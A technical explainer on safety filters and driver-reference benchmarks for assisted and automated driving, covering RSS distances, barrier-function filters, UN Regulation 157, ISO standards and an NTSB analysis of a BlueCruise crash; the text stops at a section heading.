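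Its best-known rule covers following another car. The minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time of the rear car, a_accel is the most it may accelerate during that time, b_r is the least it will brake afterwards, and b_f is the most the front car will brake.

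Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with a_accel = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s².

| | Response time 1 s | Response time 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at 30 m/s before braking | 30 m | 75 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 1 m | 6.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 128 m | 153.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Safe distance | about 103 m | about 178 m |

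The slower response adds 75 metres. Travelling at 30 m/s for another 1.5 seconds accounts for 45 of them. The other 30 come from the assumption that the car may accelerate throughout the response time and so start braking from a higher speed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, explains that the rear car may do anything within its limits during this time, and that accelerating as hard as allowed is the worst case.

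The right response time to assume depends on whether the controller or the driver has to respond. In a car with assisted driving, the controller normally reacts to the car ahead, and one second may be a fair assumption. But the driver has to react when the controller fails to detect that the car ahead is braking. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice and react, a gap of 103 metres is 75 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car would hit the stopped car at about 25 m/s, or nearly 90 km/h.

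The other assumptions matter just as much. If the same driver stayed at 30 m/s for 2.5 seconds and then braked at 8 m/s², the car would stop 28 metres short of the one ahead. With a response time of one second and braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance falls from 103 metres to 60, the familiar two-second gap.

RSS also prescribes a "proper response" for a car that gets too close. During the response time, the car may still accelerate up to the limit. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof shows that if the distance was safe just before a dangerous moment, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the model, also covers cars that meet head-on in one lane, where both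 must brake. At 15 m/s each, with a one-second response and braking at 4 m/s², they need about 104 metres between them.

RSS can run in the car as a filter, and regulators can also use it to assess automated cars for approval. In the filter, the distance to spare, d − d_min, plays the same role as h.

### Adding the driver's command

The rules so far assume that the filter decides what the car does. In shared control the car responds to the sum or average of two commands. In the simplest case,

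ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·(u_driver + u_controller)

where f describes how the car moves without any command and g how it responds to one.

If the controller can't cancel the driver's command, the safe set shrinks. Suppose the controller can brake at 5 m/s² but the driver may be accelerating at 2 m/s². Only 3 m/s² of braking is then guaranteed, and stopping from 20 m/s takes 67 metres instead of 40. In a car whose pedals only send signals to a computer, software can ignore the accelerator and bring the stopping distance back to 40 metres, but the driver can then no longer override the controller.

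Designers can also assume that the driver will behave sensibly. If they assume that nobody accelerates towards a stationary lorry at more than 0.5 m/s², the distance falls to 44 metres. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake would break that assumption.

The driver also reacts to the filter, for example by pressing the accelerator harder when the car slows for no visible reason, so a full analysis has to include a driver model.

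### How much freedom to assume for the driver

A safety system can allow for everything the driver could physically do. Volvo's City Safety system did something like this at speeds below 35 mph. It calculated everywhere the car could be within the next half second and checked for objects there, according to *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017).

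At higher speeds the car needs longer to stop, so the system has to look further ahead. After two seconds, a car that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² could be up to 10 metres to the left or right, which is nearly three lanes each way. A filter that reacted to every object in that area would intervene constantly.

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues replaced this area with an "empirical reachable set", the smallest area that contains a chosen share of recorded drives. They collected 1,000 simulated lane changes from ten people, calculated one set for lane keeping and another for lane changing, and tested both on other recordings. In the table, "new drives inside" is the share of test drives that stayed within the set. "Size reduction" is how much smaller the set is than the area a simple physical calculation gives.

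| Situation | Share of recorded drives included | New drives inside | Size reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 100% | 98% | 64% |
| Lane keeping | 90% | 72% | 72% |
| Lane changing | 100% | 84% | 11% |
| Lane changing | 90% | 68% | 43% |

The method works well for lane keeping if the set includes every recorded drive. For lane changes, even the largest set missed 16% of new drives, although it was almost as big as the physical set. A set built from 90% of the recordings contained only about 70% of new drives, so designers can't treat the chosen percentage of recordings as the chance that the next driver will stay inside the set.

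Part of the error may come from the program that predicts whether the driver is about to change lanes. An abstract for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab reports that controllers built on this method seemed more predictable and trustworthy to users, but it gives no figures.

### When the limits drift

Some shared-control systems adjust their assistance to the driver's workload. Suppose a rule forbids a lane-centring system from changing the driver's effort by more than 20% from its recent average. A fault could raise the effort by 20%, then by another 20% once the recent average has risen to match. After four such increases, the driver would be working about twice as hard, even though each increase was within the limit.

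Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, propose a way to prevent this. They describe the vehicle and the person with two linked equations:

ẋ_v = f_v(x_v) + g_v(x_v)·(u_h + u_a)

ẋ_h = f_h(x_h, x_v) + g_h(x_h, x_v)·r

The first describes the vehicle, which responds to the human's command u_h plus the automation's command u_a. The second describes the human's internal state x_h, which depends on what the vehicle is doing and on r, the path the human wants to follow. The human's command u_h depends on x_h and r.

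The example is a simulated F-16 whose pilot tries to follow a changing pitch angle. The model pilot responds to the difference between the target and actual angles, with a gain of 3 and time constants of 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If an error of 0.1 radians suddenly appears and stays, the pilot's command jumps to 0.1 radians and then climbs towards 0.3. Workload is the square of the command plus the square of its rate of change.

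Alongside the real flight, the filter simulates the same pilot flying without assistance. It takes its limits on workload from this baseline, which a fault in the automation can't affect. A third limit keeps the real flight close to the baseline:

e′We ≤ η²

where e is the difference between the two flights, W is a matrix that weights its parts, e′We is the weighted sum of squares and η sets how much difference is acceptable. The filter gives each limit its own barrier condition and picks the permitted assistance nearest to what the automation asked for. Setting the assistance to zero always satisfies all three conditions, so the filter can always find an answer.

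The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the pilot always follows the same linear formula, that the filter has access to the path the pilot wants to follow, and that the pilot and aircraft are stable together without help. The table shows the change in average tracking error relative to the pilot flying alone.

| Automation | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
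| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter limited the damage from every fault, but it also removed more than half of the benefit of working automation, because it is designed to keep the flight close to what the pilot would have done alone. If the pilot alone would have made a serious mistake, the filter would also hold back help that could have prevented it.

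Nobody has tested this filter with people or in a car. Its safe set limits workload and deviation but does not include the road or other traffic, so a car would need separate rules to prevent collisions. It would also need a baseline for a driver who may steer quite differently when the automation is on, as the only participant in Mai, Julius and Mishra's experiment did.

### Asking whether any controller could succeed

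A barrier function is used to check one controller design. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) ask more broadly whether a strategy exists that guarantees safety, given a model of the driver and a list of things the automation can do.

They began with a driver model in ACT-R, adapted from Salvucci's, that follows another car along a single lane. The model is too complicated to analyse exhaustively, so they used the L* algorithm to learn a simpler version. L* feeds the model sequences of time gaps, divided into four levels, and records its simulated thoughts and the resulting acceleration. If two sequences always lead to the same later responses, L* treats them as leading to the same state. It then compares the simple version with the original on random sequences and corrects any differences. The resulting machine has 13 states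 and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and gap level.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues then set up a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver and sensor errors. The tool UPPAAL solves such games backwards. It starts with a list of collisions and repeatedly adds every state from which the automation can't avoid a state already on the list, until the list stops growing. If the starting state is not on the list, the automation has a winning strategy. Otherwise, no strategy using the automation's current actions can guarantee safety under that driver model, and the designers must give the automation more actions or study the driver more closely.

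UPPAAL found a winning strategy with three modes. Normally, the automation passes the driver's acceleration through unchanged. When the time gap or the time to collision gets short, it prompts the driver to check the gap again. If either becomes critical, it brakes the car at 1 to 3 m/s².

The guarantee covers a much narrower situation than RSS does. The car in front follows a set speed profile, whereas RSS allows it to brake at any moment. The game defines a collision as the rear car's position passing the front car's, which ignores the cars' length. The learned driver always responds to the same sequence in the same way. The simulation excerpt in Hajnorouzi and colleagues' paper also has an unexplained mismatch. In normal mode, the driver chose to brake at 2 m/s² but the car accelerated at 1 m/s², although the strategy should have passed the driver's choice on.

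Their full method would test the strategy against the original ACT-R driver and use any failures to improve the simple version. They have not yet done this or tried the strategy with real drivers. They have shown that the calculation is possible, which helps in comparing designs, but not that the strategy would keep a real driver safe.

### Whether the guarantee holds

These methods rest on much the same argument:

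1. The vehicle model correctly predicts how the car will move.
2. The sensors correctly measure the car and its surroundings.
3. The driver stays within the assumed set of behaviour.
4. From every state in the safe set, at least one available command keeps the car in it.
5. Therefore, a car that starts in the safe set and always receives such a command never leaves it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true on a real road.

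The filter's vehicle model can become inaccurate because grip, tyre wear and load all change, and a car can go from dry asphalt to ice in a second. Designers say they can treat such errors as the worst disturbance within some range, or give the filter the current friction, as Sahin and colleagues do, though something then has to estimate that friction. Always assuming the worst is safe but overly cautious. A filter that always assumed μ = 0.4 would demand more than twice the necessary stopping distance on a road where μ is 0.9.

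A filter can only use the distance its sensors measure. If the lorry is 50 metres away but the radar measures 60, the barrier condition with k = 1 lets the driver hold 20 m/s when it should require braking at 2.5 m/s². Designers can add a margin for small errors, but it won't help if the radar misses the lorry altogether.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to reduce the risk of missing objects. If each fails dangerously about once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testers could then check each system separately with roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because heavy spray or an oddly shaped load may make both systems fail at once, and an attack could be designed to do so.

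The lane-change data show how often drivers can leave the set of expected behavior that researchers built from other drives. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest comparing the driver's actions with the model's predictions and no longer relying on the model when they differ. This works only if the difference appears early enough to act on. The alternative is to enlarge the set, which leads to more unwanted interventions.

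A more cautious safety filter can make a fleet less safe if its needless interventions lead drivers to switch it off. Suppose a group of cars gets into 100 dangerous situations. A cautious filter would catch all 100 but intervene needlessly 5,000 times, while a more relaxed one would catch 80 and intervene needlessly 500 times. If a third of drivers switch the cautious filter off, it catches only about 67. Oh and colleagues mention that some drivers switch off lane-keeping systems that bounce the car between the lane markings, even though the systems work. The researchers propose making interventions smaller instead of rarer. The drivers in their experiment accepted this well, but they had volunteered to race in a simulator for 20 minutes, and commuters may be less patient.

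Sometimes no safe command exists. If a load falls off a lorry 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, the car would need 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², and there may be no room to swerve. Designers reply that the guarantee applies only while the car is in the safe set, and that events like this can push it out. RSS still requires the driver or controller to avoid the crash if they can do so without causing another.

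The filter may also fail to find a safe command when one exists. The filter that Sahin and colleagues built tries 129 possible commands at each step. If none passes, it uses a recovery policy that the network learned during training, for which they have no proof either.

Uzun and Yildiz avoid the problem by making "no assistance" a command that is always available. That is reasonable for a pilot who is already flying the aircraft, but if a car's driver has stopped paying attention, switching off the assistance would leave nobody steering.

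## The competent driver as a standard for automated driving

A safety filter enforces limits that its designers chose, but an authority that approves cars for sale has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough. No car can avoid every crash, so regulators usually compare the system with a human driver. UN Regulation 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 3 lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It forbids an active system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

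### Which driver to compare with

The average driver would be easier to measure, because crash statistics already describe average driving, but that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose drivers crash once per million kilometres when sober and alert, and 11 times per million when impaired. If 10% of all kilometres are driven impaired, the average is two crashes per million. An automated car that crashes 1.5 times per million kilometres is safer than the average, but a sober, alert driver who switches it on becomes 50% more likely to crash.

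A serious argument for accepting that car anyway is that crashes would fall by a quarter if it did all the driving. In practice, though, its benefit depends on who uses it, and an authority approving a car cannot reserve it for people who would otherwise drive drunk. Requiring the skill of the best driver would be too strict, since it would keep cars off the road that are safer than almost all human drivers.

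The competent and careful driver is a standard, not a prediction of what real drivers do. Wang and colleagues take "careful" to mean recognising a risk in time and "competent" to mean handling it well. They warn that a driver who is too careful makes a poor reference, because cars built to match would hold up traffic. Japanese researchers set the values for one of the models in Regulation 157 from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers, so that the model would represent a competent driver.

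The comparison also avoids the huge distances that road tests need, because engineers can simulate a reference driver and an automated system in the same scene in seconds. If the reference driver avoids the collision, Regulation 157 classes the scene as preventable. The regulation offers its driver models as guidance and notes that an automated system may avoid some collisions that no person could.

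### Four benchmarks for a cut-in

In a cut-in, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran four benchmarks on this manoeuvre.

The simplest is a rule in the main text of Regulation 157. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s and TTC the time to collision in seconds. Engineers measure TTC when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v_rel shows where the rule comes from: the gap must exceed the distance that closes during a 0.35-second delay, plus the distance that closes while braking at 6 m/s². The rule applies only if the other car keeps a constant, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

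The careful and competent driver model represents a human driver who ignores another car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.59 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp describe the timing differently, with a 0.6-second delay once the time to collision drops below two seconds, and they include a slight slowing as the driver releases the accelerator. Two studies of this model may therefore have simulated different drivers.

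RSS, used as a benchmark, brakes as soon as the distances ahead and to the side are both shorter than the safe minimum. With the braking and response values used earlier, a car at 30 m/s must stay at least 134 metres behind a car at 20 m/s. In most cut-ins the distance ahead is therefore already too short, so the sideways distance determines when RSS brakes.

The Fuzzy Safety Model describes a driver who anticipates. It responds if the other car is ahead, slower and moving closer sideways, and would get across before the automated car had passed it. It then compares the gap with two distances:

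d_safe = v·τ + v²/(2 × 4) − v_o²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = v·τ + v²/(2 × 6) − v_o²/(2 × 7)

where v and v_o are the speeds of the automated car and the other car, and τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. "Fuzzy" means that danger is a matter of degree. After setting aside a two-metre margin, the model rates the gap from 0 at d_safe to 1 at d_unsafe, and brakes at up to 4 m/s² in proportion. A separate rating for imminent collisions, which uses the closing speed, raises the braking to between 4 and 6 m/s².

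The rating does not always change gradually. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the two distances for imminent collisions become equal when the automated car would be the slower one after the reaction time. The rating then jumps from 0 to 1.

### One cut-in worked through

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s. A car 24 metres ahead in the next lane, doing 20 m/s, starts to move into the automated car's lane at a steady sideways speed of 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide.

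The other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking after 1.15 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 12.5 metres, so the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. This is above the rule's threshold of 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision. A car that reacts in 0.35 seconds has 9 metres left and needs 8.3 metres to avoid it.

The careful and competent driver starts braking after 0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds, with 8.75 metres left. This driver eventually brakes harder than the rule assumes, but the braking takes time to build up, so the driver needs 9.5 metres to match the other car's speed. The cars therefore collide at a closing speed of about 3 m/s.

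The Fuzzy Safety Model registers a risk as soon as the other car starts to move across. Its safe distance is 108 metres and its unsafe distance is 69 metres, so a gap of 24 metres gets the highest risk rating. Braking starts after 0.75 seconds, when the gap is 16.5 metres. Even if the deceleration never exceeded 4 m/s², the gap would shrink by only another 14 metres, so the cars would not collide.

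| Benchmark | Braking starts | Result | Must the system avoid this collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.5 s | Avoided | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver | 1.525 s | Collision | No, it counts as unpreventable |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0.75 s | Avoided | Yes |

Regulation 157 therefore describes a competent and careful driver in two ways, and such a driver would crash here under only one of them. The rule in the main text is binding and would settle this case.

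If the other car moves across at 2 m/s instead, the driver model needs about 17 metres when the tyre is 0.3 metres over the line, compared with 13 before. The rule no longer applies, because the movement has been visible for only 0.58 seconds. An authority would then depend more on the driver models in an abrupt cut-in, where their delays matter most.

### Testing the models against people

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both driver models on 38 real near-crashes. The recordings came from SHRP2, an American study that filmed more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own routes for up to three years. In each case, another car cut in and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model brake instead.

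| | Careful and competent driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the person | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the person | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The careful and competent driver model crashed in three of those 24 (13%), and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. People seem to respond sooner when a car swerves in than when it drifts in, but in both cases the model brakes a fixed time after the other car reaches the same position. The volunteers began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of the events, and the model did so in 35% of the events in which it braked.

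The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than two seconds before the person did in five events, and once for a car two lanes away. Its formulas make it brake early for small sideways movements. If a car 60 metres ahead is 10 m/s slower and drifts towards the line at 0.25 m/s, the model brakes at 4 m/s², although the gap would take six seconds to close and the drift may be ordinary wandering. Olleja and colleagues report that an earlier assessment using drone recordings of German motorways, *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, found the same tendency in everyday traffic, where the model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane marking.

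Olleja and colleagues conclude that the late-braking model is neither competent nor careful and that the other model may be too careful. The evidence against the late-braking model is stronger, because a model used as a driver standard should not crash where ordinary volunteers, two thirds of them under 35, did not. However, the sample makes the volunteers look better than they are, because it contains only events in which they avoided a crash, and the researchers had excluded events in which distraction played a part.

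The case against the Fuzzy Safety Model is weaker. SHRP2 identified near-crashes partly by hard braking, so a careful driver who eased off as soon as the other car began to drift might never have entered the sample. The model may therefore seem to react early because the comparison includes few of the most careful drivers. The drone recordings are better evidence of needless braking because nobody selected them for danger.

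If the reference driver reacts too late, an authority may excuse a system that crashes where an attentive person would not. If it reacts too early, the authority may classify as preventable a crash that no person could have prevented, and a manufacturer may build a car that brakes whenever a vehicle in the next lane drifts slightly. Such braking would annoy passengers and be hard for drivers behind to predict.

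Whether a system passes or fails can also depend on how engineers simplify the other car's movements. De Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 recorded cut-ins and ran each with ten different starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. All four benchmarks had many collisions, including some in which the other car hit the automated one from the side. The researchers then replaced the recorded movements with simplified ones, such as the constant speeds that Regulation 157 assumes, and some results changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Other simplifications came closer to the original results.

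Neither driver model in Regulation 157 can steer, and both describe only the last few seconds before a possible crash. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated testing for concentrating on collision avoidance. Much careful driving happens earlier, for example when a driver drops back to make room for a car whose lane is ending.

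### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, the robotaxi company, developed a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Olleja and colleagues describe a model in which the driver responds to surprise, expecting other cars to carry on much as they are and revising that expectation when one does something unexpected. The revision is faster for a sudden swerve than for a slow drift, so the response time depends on the situation. Something close to this is missing from the careful and competent driver model, which uses fixed delays.

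In 2022 Waymo used NIEON to claim that its software avoids more crashes than an attentive person would. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, the company reported that NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, because nobody keeps their eyes on the right hazard for a whole journey. But Waymo designed both the benchmark and the software, and the simulations tested how the software responds to other people's mistakes, not how often it makes its own. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the approach for future benchmarks, and the near-crashes they studied would make a useful independent test of it.

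### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers only automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted much broader rules for automated driving systems. AFP reports that WP.29 approved identical requirements in two votes because countries belong to two different agreements. The results are Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement, and draft UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement. Countries that apply Regulation 185 will accept each other's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement.

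Regulation 185 is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, which began a six-month objection period. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. AFP counts 62 members, so 13 objections would block it. If fewer object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the six-month objection period rules that out for Regulation 185.

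Under the draft global regulation, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft does not cover assisted driving, which has its own UN regulation, No. 171.

The way manufacturers show that they meet the standard has changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes rules that depend less on fixed tests with pass marks and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

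Negotiators are also drafting guidance on how to interpret the standard. An amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, allowing for differences between countries. They could use a reference driver, judge the system's behaviour directly or combine methods, and the guidance would not presume that any one approach is better. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the May draft creates no new obligations.

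This flexibility makes sense because a car that can steer round a hazard should not have to copy a model that can only brake, and writing today's driver models into law would preserve their faults. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the driver model its car is judged against. In the worked cut-in, the collision is excusable under one official model but not under another. "Competent and careful" will therefore mean different things for different cars unless authorities make manufacturers justify their choice of model against records of real drivers.

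### What a safety case assumes about drivers

A reference driver is a benchmark against which the system is compared. Two engineering standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, include the car's own driver in the safety case, as someone who may prevent a crash or help to cause one.

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering motor that suddenly pulls to one side. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where it could do so (exposure), and how easily people could avoid the harm (controllability). The three ratings set a safety integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements for design and testing. The table shows the effect of controllability for a hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings.

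| Controllability | Share who can usually avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | B |
| C2 | 90% or more | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D |

If a designer limits the steering motor's torque so that nearly anyone can hold the wheel straight, they may be able to reclassify the hazard from C3 to C1. The hardware and software can then be developed less rigorously because the driver is expected to keep control, so the evidence for that expectation matters.

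Showing that drivers can control a fault requires testing many of them. If a tenth of all drivers could not control it, a test with 20 people would have a 12% chance of finding no one who failed. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can control the fault, 29 people must all succeed, and to show it for 99%, 299 must. The people tested must also resemble the drivers on the road. ISO 26262 assumes a licensed driver who is fit to drive and takes due care, but someone who has barely touched the wheel during months of lane centring may respond later than a volunteer in a two-hour trial. At Level 3, where the fallback user may be reading, engineers have little reason to count on a quick correction.

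ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. If a radar works as designed but its software classifies a stopped lorry as roadside clutter, there is no fault to analyse under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 treats this as an insufficiency of the intended function. Engineers look for the conditions that expose such insufficiencies, reduce the risk, and then search for dangerous scenes they had not thought of. Wang and colleagues explain that the validation target can be a crash rate per kilometre, while a European regulation of 2022 uses a rate per hour so that speed does not distort the figure.

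The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a driver may switch on lane centring on a country road it was not designed for, or look at a phone while supervising the system. UNECE Regulation 157 likewise requires manufacturers to guard against such misuse and includes it in its definition of operational safety. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on a warning in the manual to complete its safety case.

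A safety calculation that looks sound can be wrong if it ignores foreseeable misuse. Suppose an assisted-driving system misses a stopped vehicle once every 100,000 kilometres. If drivers catch 99% of these errors, there is one crash every 10 million kilometres. If they catch only 80%, because many have stopped watching the road, the same controller has one crash every 500,000 kilometres, which is 20 times as often.

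## Supervising an assisted car

A driver who supervises an assisted car does little of the driving but has to notice every failure that matters, usually without an alarm. On a quiet motorway, this can mean going an hour without having to intervene and then having two seconds to brake for a stopped car that the controller has not detected.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons for doubting that people can do this job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about operators of industrial plants, but the argument carries over to driving:

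1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the person the rest, including noticing failures and taking over.
2. People cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes.
3. An alarm does not solve this, because someone has to notice when the alarm fails.
4. Skills fade without practice, yet the person has to take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal ones.
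5. Therefore, the more reliable the automation is, the worse prepared the person will be for the failures that remain.

The first premise is true of assisted driving by definition, since a Level 2 system detects only some hazards and the driver must catch the others. For example, above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because a radar can mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) adds that the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit, so drivers had to cover for a gap that Ford had not specifically described to them.

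Experiments support the second premise, although they measure slightly different things. In one laboratory study cited by the NTSB, people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. This result shows the effect of hazards being rare rather than the effect of watching for a long time. On real roads, drivers often choose to stop watching and do something else before their vigilance fails.

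The third premise fits the two BlueCruise crashes described below. Neither car braked, and in both the driver-monitoring software rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash.

The fourth premise has the least support from driving data. Neither the crash investigations nor the studies of everyday driving that the NTSB cites measured whether drivers had lost skill. Someone who uses lane centring on the motorway still steers through town, whereas a plant operator may go months without controlling anything by hand.

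A better controller can make the pair worse even if drivers' skills do not fade. In the earlier example of missed stopped vehicles, drivers who caught 80% of the controller's errors had a crash every 500,000 km. With a controller that erred 100 times as often, a wary driver who missed only one in 1,000 of its errors would crash half as often. This comparison assumes that the relaxed drivers are 200 times as likely as the wary one to miss an error, so it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

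### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's records show no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Another driver had come upon it shortly before and changed lanes in time. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

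The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, told police he was following navigation directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze and triggered a visual warning and a chime twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds.

There is a record of where he looked during the last five seconds. The table gives the distance to the Honda at the start of each glance, calculated at a constant 33.4 m/s.

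| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 m | Centre screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 m | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 m | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 m | Road |

He therefore looked at the road for a total of one second out of the five. An earlier passage in the NTSB report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the individual times in its analysis account for all five seconds, including one second looking at the road. The system recorded gaze five times a second, so each time could be off by about 0.2 seconds.

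### Whether the last glances could have saved him

The NTSB assumes in its own calculations that a car like this can brake at 1 g (9.81 m/s²) on a dry, level road after 0.2 seconds in which the brakes build up. Stopping from 33.4 m/s then takes

33.4 × 0.2 + 33.4²/(2 × 9.81) = 63.5 metres

which the car covers in 1.9 seconds if it does not slow down. The driver's foot had to be on the brake by then.

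A driver's response time depends partly on how long the driver has just looked away from the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers looked at something inside the car and then met a hazard when they looked up. They took 1.5 seconds on average to respond if they had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds if they had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds. The San Antonio driver had been looking at the screen for at least 1.4 seconds before his first glance at the road, so either figure could apply.

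If he had recognised the danger at the start of that first glance and responded in 1.5 seconds, he would have started braking with 70 metres left and stopped about 7 metres short of the Honda. With a response time of 2 seconds, he would have had 53 metres left and hit it at about 31 mph. He could still have steered round it, because traffic was sparse and he had 1.6 seconds to move two metres sideways, which takes 0.9 seconds at 5 m/s².

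The driver's second glance came too late to avoid the collision. Even if he had braked the instant he looked up, the car would have hit the Honda at about 31 mph. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it would have hit at nearly full speed. At his last glance, the Honda was 7 metres away.

So only the first glance could have prevented the crash, and only if 0.4 seconds was long enough to see that the Honda was not moving. The main clue was looming, the growth of the Honda's image as he approached. If the Honda was 1.75 metres wide, its width in his view grew from 0.83° to 0.94° during that glance. An alert driver might notice such a change, but a driver expecting an open road could easily miss it.

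The alert 8 seconds before impact gave the driver a better opportunity. The Honda was then 267 metres away, over four times the stopping distance, so a driver who looked up at the chime and kept watching the road would have had plenty of time to stop. But even a brief look at the road restarted the system's five-second count, so the driver could go back to the screen without another warning.

### The Philadelphia crash

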